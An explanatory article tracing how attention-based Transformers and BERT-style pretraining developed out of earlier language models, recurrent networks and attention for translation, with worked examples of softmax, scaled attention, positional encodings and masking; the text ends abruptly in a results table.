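# Attention-based Transformers and BERT-style pretraining: how they became the default for language understanding

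## Neural networks for language before 2017

The Transformer is a type of neural network for processing text and other sequences. A team at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, directly relates the words of a text to each other, whereas earlier networks worked through the text one word at a time. BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018, uses only the encoder, the half of the Transformer that reads text, and is trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model fills in hidden words in a very large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of labelled examples to learn one task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. This method became the default for language understanding, and the larger models behind today's chatbots also build on the Transformer.

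Most of the Transformer's components existed by 2016, as did the problems it solved. Those problems are easiest to see in earlier networks.

### From text to numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so a system must first split a text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Early translation networks used whole words as tokens, typically keeping the 30,000 to 50,000 most frequent and replacing every other word with a single "unknown" marker. This lost names and rare words, and it worked especially badly for languages such as German, whose speakers freely build new compounds like *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* (sewage treatment plant).

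Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, solved this with byte pair encoding, a method borrowed from data compression. It first splits every word into single characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. It then counts all neighbouring pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats. Their example dictionary contains only *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. After four merges, the vocabulary includes "low" and a word-final "er", so the system can write *lower*, which is not in the dictionary, as "low" + "er". Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. The only setting to choose is the number of merges, which determines the vocabulary size.

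Each token in the vocabulary then gets an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that stands for it inside the network. These numbers usually start out random and change during training, so that tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors. (Researchers also learned such vectors in advance from unlabelled text, an early form of pretraining.)

Embeddings became established in the field largely through language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word given the words before it. The historical overview *Language Models* traces the idea to Andrey Markov, who in 1913 counted by hand how vowels and consonants follow one another in the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Later systems counted sequences of words, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word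 sequences, and no corpus contains more than a tiny fraction of them. In 2001 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues replaced the table of counts with a neural network that took the embeddings of the preceding words as input and needed far fewer parameters.

### How a network learns

A neural network multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve and repeats this over several layers. At the end, a language model produces one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities:

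pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Exponentiation makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The cross-entropy loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the correct token had probability 0.67 and 2.41 if it had 0.09. Averaging over a text gives the model's loss on that text, and raising e to that average gives the perplexity, which is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A strong recurrent model of 2018 had a perplexity of about 57 on *Wall Street Journal* articles with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, where guessing uniformly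 would give 10,000.

The weights start out random, and gradient descent improves them. For a small batch of examples, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall for a slight change in each individual weight. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. The networks of the period were already large. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) trained 384 million weights this way, using batches of 128 sentences and going through 12 million pairs of English and French sentences seven and a half times.

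### Reading one token at a time

Bengio's network took a fixed number of preceding words. A recurrent neural network has no fixed limit. It keeps a vector called the hidden state and updates it at every token, combining the old state with the embedding of the new token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The function f uses the same weights at each step, so one network can process a text of any length. The state after the last token is a summary of the whole text.

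Recurrent networks are hard to train on long texts. If a wrong prediction at the end of a passage depends on a word near its beginning, the correction has to travel back through every step between them, and each step multiplies it by some factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the correction to less than 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it almost 14,000 times. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analysed these vanishing and exploding gradients and proposed preventing explosions by scaling down any gradient that grows beyond a set size. Most researchers dealt with vanishing gradients by using the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 1997. An LSTM carries a second vector from step to step and changes it mainly by addition, so corrections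 shrink more slowly as they travel back along it. Learned "gates", with values between 0 and 1, control how much of this memory to keep and how much new information to add.

Even so, LSTMs gradually lose information about early words. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) measured this by taking a trained LSTM language model and altering the text that preceded each prediction. Removing everything more than about 200 tokens back made almost no difference. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference either, but replacing them with random words made the predictions worse. This suggests that the model still used the distant text, roughly for its topic, but not its word order. The experiment may overstate how much the model relied on distant text, because the model was not trained on altered text and would probably have coped better if it had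 been.

Recurrent networks are also slow, because the state at each token depends on the state at the one before. A sentence of 50 tokens therefore takes 50 steps in sequence, however many processors are available. Graphics processors (GPUs) do thousands of calculations at once, and a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity unused. Sutskever and colleagues reported processing about 1,700 words a second on one GPU. They then placed each of their four LSTM layers on its own GPU and spread the final softmax over four more. With eight GPUs they processed 6,300 words a second, less than four times as many, and training still took about ten days.

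### Translation through a single vector

Sutskever and colleagues built an encoder-decoder from two LSTMs. The encoder reads the source sentence. The decoder starts from the encoder's final state and produces the translation word by word, each time taking its own previous word as input. Everything the decoder receives about the source sentence has to fit into that final state, which in this system held 8,000 numbers whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

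Researchers usually compare translation systems by their BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100. BLEU counts how many of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human reference translation, combines the four proportions, and marks down translations that are too short. A good translation in different words loses points, so BLEU is a poor measure of any single sentence and is mostly useful for comparing systems on the same large test set. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that common ways of preparing the reference text shift the score by as much as 1.8 points. By comparison, subword tokens gained Sennrich and colleagues at most 1.3 points over a system that looked up rare words in a dictionary. A gain that small means very little when the two scores come from different papers rather than from one team scoring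 both systems in the same way.

By this measure the encoder-decoder did surprisingly well. Five of Sutskever's LSTMs together scored 34.8 on English-to-French translation, against 33.3 for a conventional system that assembled translations from a table of phrases. But the score depended on the order of the source words, which pointed to a weakness. Feeding in the source sentence backwards raised a single LSTM's score from 25.9 to 30.6 and cut its perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7. Reversal adds no information, but it puts the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation. Sutskever and his colleagues believed that these short distances made the network easier to train.

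*On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) showed the problem more clearly in a smaller model with 1,000 hidden units. The model scored 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but 13.9 on the whole test set, while the phrase-based system scored 32.0 and 33.3 respectively. One long source sentence was about balancing access to licensed marijuana against a ban on cannabis businesses near schools, but the model's French translation was about children's rights and a blood-collection company. Cho's team argued that a fixed-length vector lacks the capacity for a long, complicated sentence, so the network drops parts of it. Sutskever's team, however, reported no difficulty with long sentences. The two results are compatible if the limit depends on the size of the vector and the ease of training, since Sutskever's model was much larger and was helped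 by reversing the source sentences, while Cho's was trained only on sentences of up to 30 words.

### Attention in 2014

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed the single vector. Its encoder keeps one vector, called an annotation, for every source word. Two recurrent networks produce the annotations, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards, so the annotation hⱼ of word j reflects the words on both sides of it. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder builds a new summary of the source in three steps.

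1. A small network a compares the decoder's current state sᵢ₋₁ with each annotation and gives an alignment score, which measures how well source word j matches the word due at position i: eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ).
2. A softmax over the source words turns these scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1.
3. The annotations, each multiplied by its weight, add up to a context vector: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ.

The decoder then uses cᵢ, together with its own state and the previous word, to predict the next word.

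Suppose the system is translating "the man" into French. It has to choose among the articles *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*, and the right choice depends on the noun. If, for illustration, the scores for "the" and "man" are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the context vector is 0.73 times the annotation of "the" plus 0.27 times that of "man". This mixture contains the information needed for *l'homme*. A rule that tied each French word to exactly one English word would leave the noun out of the choice of article.

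The scoring network learns sensible word alignments without labels showing which words correspond. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent trains it along with the rest of the model. When translating "European Economic Area" into French, the trained system put its weight on "Area" to write *zone*, then moved back through the other two words to write *économique européenne*.

With the same data and training procedure, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Without attention, the score fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the attention model's score held steady even at 50 words and beyond. On sentences without unknown words, an attention model trained for longer reached 36.2, slightly above the phrase-based system's 35.6. The attention model also had the extra backward-reading encoder, so attention may not explain the whole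 gain. But the pattern by sentence length is what one would expect if the single vector had been limiting the model without attention.

Attention requires one score for every pair of source and target words, or 900 scores for a 30-word sentence and a 30-word translation. "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" describes this as acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but a possible limit on other tasks. To save computation, its scoring network had only one layer; the Transformer later used a scaled dot product instead. The system still relied on recurrent networks, so it had to process each sentence step by step.

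### Attention without recurrence

Two years later, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues at Google (2016) showed in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* that the recurrent part was unnecessary for at least one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that matching up small pieces of the two sentences is often enough. If one sentence says that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning, then "Bob is awake" follows from pairing "cannot sleep" with "awake", and "It is sunny outside" can be ruled out by pairing "thunder and lightning" with "sunny".

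Their model works directly on word embeddings. The *attend* step computes, for every word in each sentence, a weighted average of the words in the other sentence. The weights come from a softmax, as in Bahdanau's system, but the score is the dot product of two transformed word vectors. In the *compare* step, a small network takes each word together with its average and produces a comparison vector. The *aggregate* step adds up these vectors and passes the sums to a classifier. The computation for each word doesn't depend on the result for the previous word, so a processor can handle all the words at once.

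On SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs from Stanford, the model classified 86.3% of test pairs correctly with 382,000 weights, not counting embeddings. The best LSTM-based model matched that accuracy with 3.4 million weights. Adding an optional step, in which each word first took in a weighted average of the words in its own sentence, raised accuracy to 86.8%. This step was a form of self-attention, later the Transformer's central operation.

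The basic model adds up vectors, which discards word order, and it wrongly judged that "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" follows from a sentence in which horses pull a carriage holding people and a dog. Two recurrent or tree-structured models got that pair right. The basic model's success is also partly due to the data, since a test does not require much understanding of sentence structure if a model can do this well while ignoring word order. Parikh and colleagues qualified their conclusion with "at least for this task".

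### What counted as language understanding

Sentence inference was one of a handful of tasks researchers used to measure language understanding, and later claims about BERT relied on the same tasks.

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text is favourable. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) had people label 11,855 sentences from film reviews and the phrases inside them. One reviewer complained that a film "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". Nearly every content word is positive, but "doesn't" reverses them all. The paper's model raised accuracy on whole sentences from 80% to 85.4%.

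In the entailment task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). SNLI took its sentences from image captions, which are short and concrete. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced MNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of text, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. In one pair, an air traffic controller "received a third transmission" from a flight, which entails that he "got a third transmission". The label is less obvious for "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", which counts as neutral although one annotator chose entailment. A leading model scored 86.7% on SNLI but 72% on MNLI, where individual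 annotators agreed with the final label 88.7% of the time.

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a question-answering dataset of 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. A system answers each question by marking a stretch of the passage, called a span. For example, a passage on weather states that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the correct span for the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The main score, F1, gives partial credit for overlap between the marked words and a human's answer. People scored 86.8 and the paper's baseline scored 51.0. Within months, a neural network had reached 70.3. Every question has an answer in its passage, so the dataset doesn't test whether a system can recognise an unanswerable question.

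**Name tagging** systems label individual tokens. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, gives the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", in which the system should mark "U.N." as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a location. A fourth category covers all other names. F1 here is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of marked names that are right and recall (R) is the share of real names found. A name counts only if the system marks it exactly. The best of sixteen systems scored 88.8 on English.

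Until 2018 most teams built a separate model for each language task. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets into one benchmark with one average score, to encourage models that carry knowledge from one task to another. Its tasks include sentiment, entailment, paraphrase, sentence similarity and grammatical acceptability. In each task, the system reads a sentence or a pair of sentences and outputs a single label or number. This format excludes name tagging, and it required changing SQuAD so that the system decides whether a given sentence contains the answer. Each task counts equally, so a pronoun puzzle with 146 test examples weighs as much as 391,000 question pairs from Quora. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the average score rose from 70.0 when GLUE opened to 83.9 by May 2019, and estimates human performance at 87.1.

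Wang and colleagues deliberately included tasks with very little training data, 634 examples in the smallest, and expected models trained from scratch on each task to fall behind. Labelled examples cost far more than raw text. The organisers of the 2003 name-tagging contest had already given participants 17 million tokens of unlabelled English news and challenged them to use it. The teams that tried cut their errors by only around 5%, and Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder concluded that the search for an excellent way to use raw text "remains open".

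## 2017: how the Transformer works

Parikh's model had compared two sentences without a recurrent network. Translation is harder because the system also has to write a new text in the right order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described a translation system called the Transformer, which keeps the encoder and decoder of earlier systems but relies on attention instead of recurrent networks in both. Jakob Uszkoreit, who had also worked on Parikh's model, had proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention.

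The Google research blog post *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) illustrates the idea with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The word "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river until the reader reaches "river" four words later, and a French translator has to choose between *banque* and *rive*. A recurrent network that reads from left to right must update its state four more times to get from "bank" to "river". A Transformer can connect the two words in a single step, and Uszkoreit reported that the English–French model did so.

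The base model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers. Every token has a vector of 512 numbers at the input and after each layer, and this size is called the model's width, or d_model. Each attention operation has eight heads that work with vectors of 64 numbers. Each layer also contains a small feed-forward network, which widens the vector to 2,048 numbers and then returns it to 512.

### From tokens to vectors

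The model first splits the sentence into subword tokens, from a vocabulary of about 37,000 entries for English–German and 32,000 for English–French. We assume each of the nine words in the example is one token. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table, multiplies it by √512 (about 22.6), and adds a second vector of 512 numbers that depends only on the token's position in the sentence. The multiplication makes the embedding larger relative to the position vector.

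The sentence is now a grid of nine rows and 512 columns. Each encoder layer takes in such a grid and returns another of the same shape. At the start, the row for "bank" is the same as it would be in a sentence about money. By the top layer, that row should contain information about the river.

### One attention step

Each head multiplies every token's vector x by three learned matrices, each with 512 rows and 64 columns:

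q = xW^Q, k = xW^K, v = xW^V

The results are the token's query, key and value. These names come from databases, where a program matches a query against a list of keys and returns the value filed under the matching key. Attention returns a mixture of all the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. To update "bank", a head takes the dot product of the query of "bank" with the key of each token, which means multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding up the products. It divides these scores by the square root of d_k, the length of the key vectors, and a softmax turns them into weights. The output is the weighted sum of the values. For all tokens together, the formula is:

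Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Each row of the matrices Q, K and V holds one token's query, key or value. For nine tokens, QKᵀ contains 81 scores, and the softmax normalizes each row of nine separately. As in Parikh's model, a GPU can process all the tokens at once.

In a small example with three tokens and d_k = 4, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing them by the square root of d_k, which is 2, gives the softmax inputs 2, 1 and 0.

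| Token | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.245) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.090, 0.090) |

Adding up the last column gives the head's output for this token, (0.755, 0.335).

Without the division, the weights would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the first token would dominate much more. The effect grows with the length of the vectors. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance d_k, so with d_k = 64 its typical size is 8. If two tokens' scores differ by 8, the softmax gives the better match a weight of 0.9997, and a small change in its score moves that weight by only about 0.0003 times as much. The gradients are then too small for gradient descent to make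 much progress. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the difference to 1, which lowers the weight to 0.731 and raises the sensitivity to 0.197.

Vaswani and colleagues suspected this explanation based on an earlier comparison, in which unscaled dot products did worse than Bahdanau's scoring network when the vectors were long. Trained queries and keys may not behave like independent random numbers, so the calculation is a rough guide to the right divisor. In practice, the dot product was faster to compute than Bahdanau's network because it reduces to matrix multiplication, for which very fast code already existed.

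### Eight heads

The weights in one head add up to 1. If the row for "bank" gives 0.7 to "river", only 0.3 remains for "arrived" and everything else, and the output blends them all into one average. The Transformer therefore runs eight heads side by side, each with its own three matrices:

MultiHead(Q, K, V) = Concat(head₁, …, head₈) W^O

headᵢ = Attention(QWᵢ^Q, KWᵢ^K, VWᵢ^V)

In this formula Q, K and V are the grids that go into the layer, before each head multiplies them by its own matrices. In self-attention all three are the same grid. Concat joins the eight outputs of 64 numbers back into 512, and the matrix W^O mixes them. Because each head works with short vectors, the eight together take about as much computation as one full-width head.

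The heads do learn different things. In pictures of the fifth encoder layer, several heads connect the verb "making" to "more difficult", some distance away in the same sentence, and two others connect "its" to the noun it stands for. Uszkoreit gives a pair of sentences in which "it" refers to an animal in one and to a street in the other. The two nouns differ in gender in French, so each needs a different pronoun. One of the eight heads shifted its weight from one noun to the other, and the model translated both sentences correctly, which Google Translate at the time did not. The researchers chose these pictures as examples, so the pictures don't show how regularly heads do this.

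### Why the model needs position signals

The attention formula doesn't depend on a token's position. In "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", the query for "bit" is compared with the same five keys, which gives the same five weights for the same five values. The order of the terms doesn't affect their sum, so "bit" gets the same vector in both sentences. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that when every token can attend to every other, shuffling the input only reorders the output vectors in the same way. Adding layers doesn't change this, because the rest of each layer processes each vector separately. Such a network treats a sentence as a bag of words, as Parikh's basic model did.

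Vaswani and colleagues solved this with the vector that the model adds to each embedding. For a token at position pos, the numbers in this vector come in 256 pairs, with i running from 0 to 255:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Counting from 0, "bank" is at position 4 and "river" at position 8. The first sine-cosine pair of the positional encoding is (−0.757, −0.654) for "bank" and (0.989, −0.146) for "river". This pair repeats about every six tokens, so on its own it does not distinguish position 4 from position 10 very well. Each later pair changes more slowly, and the last takes around 60,000 tokens to repeat. Like the hands of a clock, the pairs move at different speeds, so together they can represent both small and large differences in position.

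Sines and cosines also make relative distances easy to compute. Write ω for the speed of one pair. Then, for a shift of n places:

sin(ω(pos + n)) = sin(ω·pos) cos(ωn) + cos(ω·pos) sin(ωn)

For a fixed n, cos(ωn) and sin(ωn) are constants, and a similar identity holds for the cosine, so a single matrix can turn the signal of any position into the signal n places later. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would help heads learn rules such as "attend to the previous token", which should apply equally at the start and the end of a sentence. Learning a vector for each position instead of using a formula worked almost equally well. The team kept the sines because they might work for sentences longer than any in the training data. Later models mostly use other schemes.

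### What the feed-forward layers add

Attention moves information between tokens, but each head can only take a weighted average of value vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output always lies between the values being combined. In the worked example, every possible set of weights gives a point inside the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so no query could make that head produce (0, 0) or (2, 2). The matrix W^O then stretches and rotates the result, but in the same way for every token.

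The second half of each layer is a network that works on one token's vector at a time:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The matrix W₁ widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max function replaces negative numbers with 0, and W₂ brings the vector back to 512. Without the max function, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. All positions in a layer share the same weights, and each layer has its own weights.

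Suppose one number in the vector for "bank", a, is 1 because the word is "bank", and another, b, is 1 because attention has brought in something about water. One of the 2,048 inner numbers could be max(0, a + b − 1), which equals 1 when both features are present and 0 when either is missing. An average cannot detect such combinations. When the inner number is 1, W₂ can add a vector that stands for "riverside".

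Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied these inner numbers in a Transformer that predicts the next word. They treated each column of the first matrix as the key of a memory and the matching row of the second as its value. For 160 keys, ten from each of the 16 layers, they collected the 25 text beginnings in the training data that activated the key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to texts ending in a range of times, as in "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to texts about television programmes. Lower layers mostly responded to particular words and higher layers to topics.

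The evidence for the values is weaker. The team converted each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the text that most strongly activated the value's key. In the top layers, the two matched for about 3.5% of the memories, which is thousands of times more often than chance but leaves most values without a clear meaning. In at least two thirds of cases, the layer's prediction differed from that of every memory in it, because hundreds of memories contribute at once.

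An encoder layer of width d has 4d² weights in its attention matrices and 8d² in its feed-forward network, so the feed-forward network holds two thirds of the layer's weights. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Transformer needs these networks by training small models to predict the next token, with and without them. Removing the networks from a 20-layer model cut it from 87 million weights to 24 million and raised the loss by 0.47, which multiplies the perplexity by 1.6. But the 20 attention-only layers did almost as well as a standard four-layer model, which also has 24 million weights. The loss differed by only 0.006 in the two pairs of runs that trained without trouble.

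The remaining difference was mostly where the context gives little help and the model has to rely on what it learned in training. On science questions that come with a passage containing the answer, the attention-only model was right 74% of the time and the standard one 66%. Ndubuaku and colleagues predicted that the standard model would have a larger advantage on ordinary web text, between 0.02 and 0.05, and measured 0.040. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers store knowledge, though attention layers can evidently store a good deal too. The attention-only model took about twice as much computation per token as the standard model of equal size, which is a practical reason to keep the feed-forward layers. These models are tiny by today's standards, and the result may not carry over to large ones.

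### Residual connections and layer normalisation

Neither attention nor the feed-forward network replaces a token's vector outright. Each computes a change, which the model adds to the vector it started from. It then rescales the result:

output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

Here Sublayer is either multi-head attention or the feed-forward network. The addition is called a residual connection. It lets the vector for "bank" keep most of the information from the word's embedding while the layers add information from the rest of the sentence. The addition only works if x and the sublayer's output have the same length, which is why the embeddings and all sublayer outputs have width 512.

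*Attention Is All You Need* took layer normalisation from earlier work and did not write out its formula. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, supplied it as part of what they believed to be the first published pseudocode for any Transformer. For a token's vector e, with m the mean of its numbers and v their variance:

LayerNorm(e) = γ ⊙ (e − m) / √v + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying element by element, and γ and β are learned vectors. Without γ and β, the vector (4, 2, 0, 2), which has mean 2 and variance 2, becomes (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). This normalization keeps the numbers in a similar range from one layer to the next, however large the changes are.

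Residual connections help prevent a problem specific to attention. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that a stack of attention layers alone makes all token vectors alike. Each layer averages the vectors, which brings them closer together. Similar vectors have similar queries and therefore similar attention weights, so the next layer's averages are even more alike. As a rule of thumb, the differences between tokens can shrink a thousandfold in two or three layers, leaving "bank" and "river" with nearly the same vector, whereas ordinary repeated averaging would need about a dozen.

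A residual connection prevents this collapse by carrying each token's own vector around the averaging. Dong and colleagues also found that feed-forward layers slow the collapse and that layer normalisation does not prevent it. The results of Ndubuaku and colleagues are consistent with this. Their attention-only models kept residual connections and trained successfully with as many as 48 layers, although the deep models also needed normalised queries and keys, which the 2017 model did not have.

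### Blocking later tokens

In the encoder, any token can attend to any other, so "bank" can attend to "river". In the decoder, a token can't attend to later tokens, because the decoder has to predict them.

During training, the decoder receives the correct translation shifted one place to the right, behind a start marker. If the translation begins *Je suis arrivé sur la rive*, the model has to predict *rive* from the row that contains *la*. But *rive* is the input of the next row, so with unrestricted attention the model could copy it. The decoder therefore replaces the score of every later token with minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens no weight because e^(−∞) is 0. Papers call this a mask.

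In the worked example the three scores after division were 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the query belongs to the second token. The third token comes later, so its score becomes minus infinity, and the first two share all the weight between them:

e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.731 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 0.269

The output changes from (0.755, 0.335) to (0.731, 0.269). The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, and the third token can attend to all three. The mask lets the model make predictions at every position of a training sentence in one pass, because no position can use the token it has to predict.

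The mask also gives the model some information about word order. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with no position signals. A masked decoder with 1.3 billion weights did almost as well without them, reaching a perplexity of 13.10 against 13.05 with learned position vectors. A model without a mask, which had to fill in hidden words, did far worse, with a perplexity of 147 against 4 with position signals. The two kinds of model do different tasks, so their perplexities can't be compared with each other. Shuffling the words before a prediction raised the decoder's loss from about 4 to about 11, so it was clearly using their order.

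How the decoder recovers the order is less certain. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that it counts the tokens it can attend to. For instance, if a head weights all of them equally, the first token gets a weight of 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third, so its weight indicates the position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points instead to the similarity between the vectors of neighbouring tokens. Explicit position signals remain useful in practice. Models without them learn to prefer some positions over others only slowly at the start of training, according to *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), and they always performed slightly worse in the experiments of Haviv and colleagues.

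### Connecting the decoder to the encoder

Each decoder layer has a third part, between its self-attention and its feed-forward network, that connects it to the source sentence. The formula is the same, but the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the output of the encoder's top layer. When the decoder has written *Je suis arrivé sur la*, the query of *la* can match the key of "bank". The value *la* receives can already encode that this is a riverbank, because the encoder has six layers in which to combine "bank" with "river". This is Bahdanau's attention with dot products instead of the scoring network, and with eight heads in each of six layers.

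| Type of attention | Queries from | Keys and values from | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | source sentence | source sentence | all |
| Decoder self-attention | translation so far | translation so far | the token itself and earlier ones |
| Encoder-decoder attention | translation so far | encoder output | all of the source sentence |

After the last decoder layer, the model multiplies each vector by the embedding table, which it reuses to save weights. A softmax over the vocabulary then gives the probabilities of the next token. With a vocabulary of 37,000, the table holds about 19 million weights. The six encoder layers hold another 19 million, and the six decoder layers hold about 25 million because each decoder layer has a second attention part. The total is close to the 65 million that Vaswani and colleagues reported for the base model.

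After training, there is no correct translation to feed into the decoder. The encoder runs once, and the decoder then writes one token at a time, as in earlier systems, until it produces an end marker. A 30-token translation still takes 30 sequential steps, so most of the speed gain comes in training. The team named making generation less sequential as one of its goals for later work.

### Keeping only one half

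A translation system handles a source text that is complete from the start and a translation that it generates word by word, so two stacks with different masks are a natural design. Because attention works on any sequence of tokens, a model can also put both texts into one sequence.

Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, used only the Transformer's decoder. Their system had to write the opening of a Wikipedia article from the article's cited sources and web search results. They joined the source text, a separator token and the article into one sequence and trained the decoder to predict each next token, so it learned from the source text as well as the output. The article's tokens can attend to the source text because it comes before them, so masked self-attention replaces encoder-decoder attention. Removing the encoder cut almost half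 of the weights. Liu and colleagues suspected that an encoder and a decoder learn much of the same knowledge when the source and output are in the same language.

The decoder alone handled long inputs better than the full Transformer. The full model did best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of source text and could not learn with 2,000. The decoder kept improving up to 4,000, where the GPU ran out of memory. However, its finished articles were no closer to the real ones. On a measure of word overlap, the decoder scored 33.6 with 4,000 tokens and the full model scored 34.2 with 500.

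BERT keeps the encoder instead. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in *BERT* that a question and a passage can go into one input with a separator between them, and that unmasked self-attention then lets the words of each attend to the words of the other. In Liu's decoder, the output can attend to the source text, but the source text can't attend to the output because the source text comes first.

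An encoder can't learn by predicting the next word, because attention would give it direct access to that word, so BERT has to learn by predicting hidden words instead. An encoder also can't easily generate text from left to right. A decoder can do both, but its vector for "bank" can use only "I arrived at the bank". The word "river" comes later, so it can affect only its own vector and those of the tokens after it.

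The word "decoder" now usually refers to a model with no encoder. Devlin and colleagues note that researchers use it for any Transformer restricted to the left context, because such a model can generate text. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), introduces the Transformer as the usual architecture for large language models and concentrates on this left-to-right form. According to Phuong and Hutter, the main architectural difference between BERT and OpenAI's GPT models is the mask, with smaller differences in the feed-forward function and the placement of layer normalisation.

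## 2017–2018: why the Transformer displaced recurrent networks

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on data from WMT, a yearly translation contest whose organisers publish training texts and test sentences. The 2014 data contain 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs. The team trained on one machine with eight GPUs. The base model trained for 100,000 steps of 0.4 seconds each, or about 12 hours. A bigger version, with a width of 1,024, 16 heads and 213 million weights, trained for 300,000 steps, or 3.5 days.

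The Transformer's main rivals were GNMT, a recurrent system from Google, and ConvS2S, a convolutional one from Facebook. A convolutional network computes each token's new vector from a small window of neighbouring tokens. It can process all the windows at once, and each extra layer lets information travel further. Both rivals had ensemble versions, which average the predictions of several separately trained models.

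| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training operations (× 10¹⁸), English–German | Training operations (× 10¹⁸), English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
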